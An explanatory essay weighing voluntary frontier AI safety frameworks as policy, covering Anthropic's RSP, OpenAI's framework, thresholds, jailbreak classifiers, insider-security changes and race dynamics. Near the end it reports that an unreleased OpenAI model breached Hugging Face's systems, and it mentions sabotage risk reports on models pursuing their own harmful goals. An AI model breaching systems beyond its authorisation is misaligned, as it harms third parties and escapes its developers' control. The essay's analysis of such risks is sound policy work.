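# Voluntary Safety Frameworks for Frontier AI: The Case For and Against Them as Policy

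## What is a voluntary safety framework, and what is disputed about it?

A voluntary safety framework is a policy that an AI developer writes for itself and publishes, stating how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, automating attacks on computer networks or taking over the work of AI research. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By the end of 2025, eleven other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published frameworks, each with a different name.

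Frameworks are meant to prepare developers for dangerous abilities before models acquire them. Anthropic (2026) recalled in a review of its own policy that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023. They now browse the web, write and run code, and take many steps without human involvement, and each new ability has brought new risks. Under a framework, a developer describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and commits to particular protections if it finds them. Critics object that the same company designs the tests, judges the results and can change the tests afterwards.

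### What a framework contains

Most frameworks have four main parts. Capability thresholds are the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's existing precautions no longer suffice. Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold, and range from multiple-choice questions to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model. Safeguards are the protections required when a model reaches a threshold. They include limits on what users can get from the product and security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run without any filter. Governance covers who decides, who checks the decision, how staff can report a breach and how the company may change the policy.

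METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives a finer breakdown, comparing the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR is the non-profit that proposed such policies in 2023.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
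| Deployment safeguards | Limits on misuse of the released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop work on a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not understate a model's abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

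All twelve developers describe safeguards and some form of oversight, but fewer say when they would stop. Similar headings can cover different contents. Cohere's framework focuses more on malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophe. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while most others describe a level of ability in words. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, notes that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is, so they do not fill that gap.

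### One commitment, step by step

Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments. If a model shows a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place before work continues. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, contains a fairly detailed example concerning biological weapons.

The "if" is a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

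Anthropic first asks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. A model qualifies if its gain on automated tests in risky fields amounts to a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. It also qualifies if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. A model that meets either condition goes on to a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot show this, it must apply the safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without evidence that the model is dangerous.

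The "then" is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its deployment standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security standard requires strong protection against non-state attackers who try to steal the weights. Anthropic checks whether it has met both. In parallel, it tests whether the model needs stronger protections, because a higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Once these checks are complete, it may release the model. A Responsible Scaling Officer helps carry out the policy, and staff can report breaches to that officer anonymously. The commitment is weaker if the ASL-3 safeguards are necessary but not ready. In that case, Anthropic promises to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", and Anthropic itself judges what is acceptable.

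Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in the same month, May 2025. They included classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes and block dangerous material. But Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that it still could not tell whether the biological risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 as a similar precaution.

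Other companies set the biological threshold differently. In the texts METR compares, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers meaningful help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures added harm against a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level covers help to a person of medium skill with a known threat, or to an expert with a novel one. The choice of baseline can determine the result, because a model that explains a laboratory procedure far better than anything available in 2021 may add little to what a rival's model already offers. A developer that counted only the difference from its rivals could therefore report a small risk where OpenAI's wording would give a large one.

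### From the White House commitments to the White House accord

On 21 July 2023, before the frameworks existed, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies to manage the risks of their technology. Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its RSP on 19 September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar policies.

Sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty had kept that promise by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. IBM had instead summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Six had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI,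 the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Legislators then took up the idea. In 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large developers to have a framework, and the European Union published a code of practice that helps developers comply with its AI Act. New York and Illinois have adopted approaches similar to California's. Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026 and, among other changes, dropped its commitment to pause. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Microsoft has its own framework, but its chief executive attended the meeting with Trump without signing.

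### What is still voluntary

These laws leave frameworks only partly voluntary. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, but it can still choose most of the content. The law's text, which METR quotes, requires a description of the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" but sets none itself. The European code goes somewhat further by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, but it lets them decide what those tiers are.

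*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes this as a deliberate division of labour. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so legislators trust them to design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. On this view, legislators give companies freedom over content in exchange for information they themselves lack.

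A company's own policy may also be separate from the document it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still describes the RSP as the company's "voluntary framework" and leaves legal duties that differ from it or exceed it to separate documents. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while the compliance documents use the statutory definition. Anthropic revised the RSP four times between April and July 2026. A framework can therefore remain voluntary in substance even where a law requires the company to have one, and developers not covered by such laws need not have one.

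### Three disputes that often run together

One dispute is whether having a framework changes how a developer behaves. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers. A sceptic can reply that a company with a reputation to protect would have built them anyway. A list of the developer's safety measures cannot settle this, because it does not show what the developer would have done without a framework. There is also little outside evidence. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audit exists.

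Another dispute is whether voluntary frameworks encourage binding law or forestall it. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would inform legislation, and it points to California, New York and the European Union as places where this has happened. The opposing concern is that voluntary action reduces the demand for law. This dispute is largely separate from whether frameworks change how companies behave. Legislators could find a useful draft in a framework that changed nothing inside the company, and they could decide that no statute was necessary because a framework had greatly improved the company's safety.

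Another dispute is about what outsiders learn from a framework. Journalists, regulators and rival researchers can hold a company to a threshold it has published, but publishing one can also serve as safety-washing, the use of safety statements to appear safer than one's conduct warrants. More demanding promises do not necessarily make reporting more honest. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, relays an argument for the 2026 rewrite: when crossing a threshold brings very costly safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one. Williams and Freund conclude that the rewrite makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also conclude that the new public Risk Reports make the company more transparent, though the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

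### Compared with what?

Even people who agree on all of this could disagree about whether voluntary frameworks are good policy, because that depends on the alternative. The least demanding alternative is no framework, where each developer tests and releases models as it sees fit. Another is a legally binding framework, as in California.

Direct regulation would go further and let a public authority decide what a developer may do. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a law on 30 November 2026, which would let regulators block a model's release and its training. Ten days earlier, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the laboratories.

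The most drastic alternative is to halt the development of more capable models. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This argument does not apply to a halt that binds every developer.

The biological safeguards of May 2025 look like a clear gain over having no framework, at least if Anthropic is right that the RSP drove the work, because the company put filters on its models before anyone could settle how dangerous the models were. The filters look less secure than they would under a framework with legal backing, because they rested on a promise that bound only Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise.

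A voluntary framework is weakest, compared with direct regulation, at the decision to release. Anthropic ran the tests, found the results inconclusive and decided for itself that ASL-3 was enough. A regulator would have had to rely on tests that were no better, but would have had no financial interest in the release. Someone who favours a general halt will give the filters little credit, because they see the inconclusive results as a reason not to build more capable models at all.

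Whether a voluntary framework should be compared with no commitment or with binding regulation depends partly on what was achievable at the time. In May 2025 no American law required a framework, so the realistic alternative to Anthropic's promise was probably no promise. By the end of 2026 California had a law requiring one, and the head of a leading developer was asking for regulators who could stop a training run, which makes "better than nothing" a much weaker defence.

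## Does a framework change how a company works from the inside?

Even the claim that a voluntary framework is better than nothing assumes that it changes something inside the company. Nobody outside Anthropic could force it to keep the promises it made in 2023, so any effect had to come through its own managers and staff. Anthropic hoped the framework would act as what it calls an "internal forcing function", meaning that requiring safeguards for training and launching models would push the company to build them faster.

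### How a written requirement gains force

Suppose a research team has designed a filter that blocks questions about making dangerous pathogens. Without a framework, the filter competes with other work for the engineers' time, and it makes the product a little slower, more expensive and more annoying to use. If the company has published a rule against releasing a sufficiently capable model without such a filter, the product team wants it finished too, because the launch date depends on it.

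Someone then has to coordinate the work. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and interprets unclear passages. The officer can cite company policy when asking the sales team to change a contract, which a safety researcher would have to request as a favour.

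Holden Karnofsky thinks a framework influences a company mainly through embarrassment. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and, as Williams and Freund note, led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP. He thinks a promise can work without being unbreakable, as long as people across the company know that the goal is public and that the leadership supports it. In his view, anyone who endangers the goal will then meet resistance and may have to justify the decision to senior managers. He therefore expects most of the effect to survive the removal of the pause commitment.

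This mechanism works only if people inside the company care about the goal. Karnofsky concedes that he never thought a framework could improve a developer where nobody values safety. Evidence from Anthropic, which recruits many people because they worry about AI risk, may therefore have little bearing on other developers.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

The best-documented case is the set of protections against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic activated in May 2025. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan with four layers:

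- Access controls would let the company adjust the filters for vetted users, such as safety testers.
- Classifiers would work in real time, scoring each answer as the model wrote it so that users would not have to wait.
- Slower monitoring would follow, in which a small model might scan the material and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- Staff would look for new jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and retrain the classifiers to resist them.

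Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Engineers also had to build the classifier into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap, and change them whenever the classifier changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions it had blocked, and someone had to decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure that the companies offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. These people had different managers and different views of what was dangerous, and a lapse by any of them could leave a gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments, and Karnofsky advised them on what the standard required.

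Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the new standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the safeguards. When it switched them on for Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed them. The wording of the RSP mattered because it treated uncertainty about a threshold as a reason to act.

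Anthropic also wrote a long report for its board and the public, explaining why it believed it had met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the information in one place showed the team where the defences were weakest. The report also affected later decisions. When colleagues proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The current RSP formalises this habit by requiring Anthropic to either keep to the practices described in its Risk Reports or track and report noteworthy departures from them.

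Karnofsky concludes that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something much like the RSP. He has obvious reasons to favor this conclusion, since he helped design and carry out the policy and is married to Anthropic's president. But he also makes concessions that an advocate might have left out. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort, admits that the researchers might have done something more useful with their time, and does not count this kind of misuse among the very worst risks. These concessions make his account of what happened more credible, but he, like outsiders, cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP.

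His claim is more convincing about the coordination than about the research. An AI company might well have funded work on classifiers anyway, out of scientific interest or fear of a scandal. It would have had much less reason to require its commercial partners to use the same filters, or to make paying customers apply for exemptions, before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

### When the company changed the standard instead

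Karnofsky's account of security is less favourable. He credits the RSP with a concerted effort to protect the model weights, especially through limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are very large files, so these limits make theft slower and easier to notice. But staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought such employees were outside its scope, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the new data limits. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the whole company more secure.

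Anthropic settled the disagreement on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the safeguards, by changing the text to exclude all sophisticated insiders rather than only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It argued that the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to bring about than a theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but the company made the change just before it had to certify that it met the standard, and an outsider cannot tell whether it had found a mistake in the rule or could not comply.

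Something similar had happened two months earlier. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 the company dropped the corresponding commitment about evaluations, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short of its first RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, and left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations. In one field, it had not designed the tests to show the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. It judged the risk from all four to be minimal. Nobody could have drawn up such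 a list without written requirements, which is a real if modest benefit. But Anthropic responded partly by loosening the requirements. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that the old schedule had produced rushed tests and that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence.

### Reasons not to find a threshold crossed

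The thresholds above ASL-3 caused more serious trouble. Staff generally understood the RSP to mean that Anthropic would have to protect the weights against state-backed attackers once models could substantially help a state weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. The leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the defences in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have much the same effect. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

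An impossible requirement did not motivate people the way the classifiers had. Karnofsky says staff could gamble on long-shot projects, or improve security bit by bit and hope the deadline never came. Everyone involved in assessing a new model knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do enormous damage to the company. They also expected little public benefit, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade governments or competitors to act. Karnofsky says he felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions as a result.

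The February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for judgement. It concerned a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own harmful goals. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report anyway, as it had promised for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, the rewritten RSP removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a much higher threshold for automated research.

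This suggests that a precautionary rule is easiest to follow when the precautions already exist, though it doesn't show that the assessment was wrong. In May 2025 Anthropic could admit that it was unsure about biological risk and switch on safeguards it had spent months preparing. If the same admission had meant stopping work, the company would have faced far more pressure to resolve its doubt in favor of continuing.

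Karnofsky's remedy is to attach fewer automatic consequences to the finding, so that the people writing a Risk Report can describe the danger as they see it. One objection is that the pressure he felt was a sign that the rule had some force. Taxpayers have a reason to understate their income, and governments audit them rather than abolish the tax. Anthropic could likewise have kept the consequence and given the finding to someone with no stake in it. Karnofsky answers that outside review is still experimental and suitable reviewers may not be available, so he preferred to run trials before committing the company to it. The present RSP makes outside review compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, asks for it. Otherwise, review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information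 that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself still decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky derives a test for public safety goals from these successes and failures. A goal should be ambitious enough to make people work harder and achievable enough that they do not give up. It should also remain a good use of effort even if circumstances turn out differently than expected. Resistance to jailbreaks was ambitious and proved achievable, though he is less sure that defending a few topics very strongly was better than defending many moderately well. Protection against state attackers was ambitious but out of reach. He also thinks that people who must carry out a rule that looks pointless to them will do only what its wording requires and come to resent safety work in general.

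Anthropic applied this test when it wrote its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it may revise. For each goal, staff asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it feasible. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals. It had launched a set of unconventional security research projects and completed an internal report on how its data retention policies affected its safeguards. But launching a project falls far short of making a model hard to steal, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

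The test's main weakness is that it bases a safety standard on what a company can do rather than on what the danger requires. "Achievable" also tends to mean achievable at the company's present speed. Anthropic could protect its model weights far better if it were willing to fall behind, but Karnofsky rejects that option because he thinks less careful developers would take its place. The gap is visible in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). For models that could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

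Karnofsky accepts that the gap exists. He wants frameworks to reduce risk as much as a company can while still competing, and he does not believe any voluntary policy can make the risk low. On that view, the test is reasonable as long as nobody treats a completed roadmap as evidence that the models are safe.

### What safety staff can do with a framework

A framework could also give more leverage to employees who think their company is taking too much risk. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to a recipient they choose, and the options include an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, and the company promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. Since February 2026, employees have also been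 able to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels help most when the policy is specific, because it is much easier to prove that an evaluation was late than that the company failed to be "ambitious".

Employees also need information to act as a check. In April 2026 Anthropic promised in its RSP to give unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In July it narrowed this to at least 200 employees because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive. It promised everyone else with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred informed readers are still a considerable check, but staff outside that group can no longer compare the full report with the public one and object if the public one omits something important.

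Leadership still makes the final decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add comparatively little risk given the models other developers have. They also propose changes to the RSP, so an employee can successfully argue that the policy requires something and then see the policy changed.

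OpenAI's experience in 2024 shows how little a framework may help. OpenAI had published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In May 2024 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who together led its team for controlling future, more powerful systems, both resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but in an announcement separate from the framework. The framework dealt with testing and releasing models, so it contained little that Leike could cite in a dispute over research resources.

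OpenAI's framework did not reliably protect safety testing from a rushed launch, although a framework should help with that problem. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week and had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. If both accounts are accurate, the framework ensured that the tests took place but gave the testers no power to insist on more time.

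Later departures are harder to interpret. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 saying that no leading developer was ready, but he also wanted more freedom to publish. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on Anthropic's safeguards, including the classifiers, resigned in February 2026. He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most but did not name a rule the company had broken. Resignations are also a skewed sample, because employees who use a framework to win an argument usually stay and have no reason to publish a letter about it. Still, Sharma had worked on the safeguards that Karnofsky presents as the RSP's clearest success, and that success evidently had not removed the pressure he described.

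## Does one company's framework lead others to adopt stronger safeguards?

Even a perfect framework at Anthropic would not change other developers' models. Anthropic therefore also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them to get ahead. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early Anthropic statement about the policy, says the company published the RSP partly because it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such a policy.

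One company's framework could influence its rivals in several ways, the simplest being imitation. The first company to write one has to work out which dangers to test for, which results should cause alarm and who makes the decision. Later companies can use its framework as a starting point.

Companies also compete for staff and customers. Researchers who worry about AI risk can often choose where they work, and Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the supplier with published safety rules, although it is much easier for the bank to check that a framework exists than to judge whether it is any good.

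When several companies describe thresholds and safeguards in similar terms, critics can compare them more easily and ask why one company's are laxer, and a company with no framework has to explain why it has none. METR relied on this in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, after which outsiders would compare and criticise the policies and the developers would improve them.

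### When a promise can help

Whether one company's framework leads others to adopt stronger safeguards depends on what the companies want. Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and wait until its safeguards are ready, or rush. The numbers below are illustrative scores for how much each company likes each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
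|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to be careful, A does best by being careful too, which gets it 4 rather than 3. If A expects B to rush, A does best by rushing, which gets it 2 rather than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies would rather be careful together, but they can get stuck in a race because neither trusts the other to be careful.

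Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 to A on average, and rushing is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, so A rushes. If B publishes a framework and A's estimate rises to 60%, being careful is worth 2.8 and rushing 2.6, so A is careful. With these scores, A switches from rushing to being careful once its estimate passes 50%.

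A still has to believe B. Even if B secretly plans to rush, it wants A to be careful, because B then gets 3 instead of 2. A should therefore give more weight to evidence that is harder to fake than a document, such as a launch that B has delayed.

Now suppose that the first company to release a model wins most of the customers, so that rushing past a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
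|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets one point more by rushing, whatever B does, so B's promise cannot change A's choice even if A believes it. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2, when both could have gotten 4 by waiting.

A regulator could solve the problem by fining companies for rushing. A fine equivalent to two points would reduce the payoffs for rushing from 5 to 3 and from 2 to 0, so being careful would be the better choice in every case. OpenAI has made a related argument that a global standard would help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

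It can also help that companies release new models repeatedly. If A rushes one release and B responds by rushing every later one, A gains one point once and loses two in every later round. The threat of that response may be enough to keep both careful, as long as each can see what the other is doing. It won't restrain a company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead.

The cost of safeguards affects which of these games the companies are playing. Anthropic found it could implement the ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training or for customers, which makes rushing more tempting.

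### Would rivals match a promise or a pause?

Karnofsky thinks the situation in 2026 is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would welcome an agreement that bound them both. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see another developer's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Such a company may prefer an open race to a joint pause, so neither a promise nor an actual pause by Anthropic would give it a reason to slow down.

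He also expects that a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. If he is right, competition for staff can hurt the careful company. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may have less influence over a later agreement.

Karnofsky doesn't name the companies he has in mind, so his claim is hard to check, and it is convenient for a developer that would rather keep going. But his argument requires only one such rival, and it is plausible that one exists. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, and he would not want Anthropic to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible.

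Karnofsky wrote this in February 2026, and leading developers have since slowed down somewhat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Mathur reported later that month that Anthropic had moved its own next model to January. These delays count against the idea that no leading company will ever delay for safety. They are much weaker evidence about the companies just behind, which were the ones Karnofsky worried about.

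A company may learn more from its own accidents than from a competitor's policy. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards date from an incident in July 2026, when one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise links the changes to that breach and to OpenAI's finding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

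### Copying the document and copying the safeguard

Other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published its RSP. OpenAI published a trial version of its own three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In the Seoul commitments, made the same month, a larger group of companies publicly agreed to publish frameworks by the AI summit in France in February 2025. This deadline put some pressure on companies that lagged behind, though not all of them met it.

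It is harder to show that Anthropic caused the spread. METR was already discussing such policies with several parties in September 2023, and the British government was promoting the idea around the same time. The frameworks may resemble one another partly because the same people encouraged all the companies to write them.

There is better evidence that companies borrowed from each other's texts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated RSP. In another footnote, it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with risks under Californian and European law, draws on METR's original proposal.

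A company can copy the structure of another's framework without copying its strictness. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed OpenAI's trial version as the company's equivalent of an RSP. A day later, the author added that they were seriously worried that the thresholds were far too high, and that a system might be able to kill everyone without reaching the "Critical" level in any category. METR had hoped that outsiders would make this kind of comparison.

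The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Yet a third of the frameworks in METR's comparison left out when the company would halt development, which is the most demanding part of that promise.

The evidence that safeguards spread is weaker. Anthropic claims only that "some companies" have added classifiers like its own against biological weapons. Even those companies may not have been following Anthropic. OpenAI's own framework required it to have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model with High biological capability, so it had a reason to build filters whatever Anthropic did. The developers that strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 may all have been reacting to similar results from their own tests. Stronger evidence would be a company adding a safeguard that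 its own rules did not yet require, soon after a rival had shown that it worked.

Documents are also much easier to copy than safeguards. A policy team can read its rivals' frameworks and write another one in a few months, while a classifier takes sustained work across a company, as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards did. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, shows that a company can change its text before its models follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that the October 2026 revision echoed Anthropic's use of a written constitution. OpenAI conceded that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

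Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and expected the wording to improve their conduct. He now expects committed employees at some companies to do useful things in the spirit of the policy, and other companies to match whatever parts are visible. His newer view seems to better describe what happened with the classifiers, which outside testers can try to defeat. It gives less reason to hope that companies will match each other's protection of model weights, because outsiders cannot easily see how good that protection is. Imitation can also lower standards, and some critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite fear that other companies will copy its weaker commitments.

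### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can also make its obligations depend on its rivals' conduct. METR proposed an escape clause in 2023 because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead. Under this clause, a developer could continue past its limits if it believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the state authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits that applied to every developer.

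These conditions would make the clause embarrassing to use, which gives a company a reason to finish its safeguards instead. But they depend on the company being able to tell when its work has become dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks METR's text overestimated how much capability tests would reveal. If a company's tests stay as inconclusive as Anthropic's were on biological risk, it may never conclude that its work is dangerous, and so may never have to make the announcement.

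OpenAI adopted a narrower provision in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The provision drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

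This provision could lower standards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10. OpenAI's score 8, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards that score 3. OpenAI could argue that dropping to 4 would add little risk, because people who want to misuse a model will use the rival's, and that 4 is still more protective than 3. A third company with the same provision could then do the same. Each decision looks defensible by itself, but together they would bring both companies' safeguards down almost to the level of the least careful company's.

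The lower standard could also remain after the rival strengthens its safeguards. If the rival later improved to 8, people looking for a weakly protected model would turn to the two companies still at 4. OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, so it might then raise them again. But the provision doesn't require it to restore the old level.

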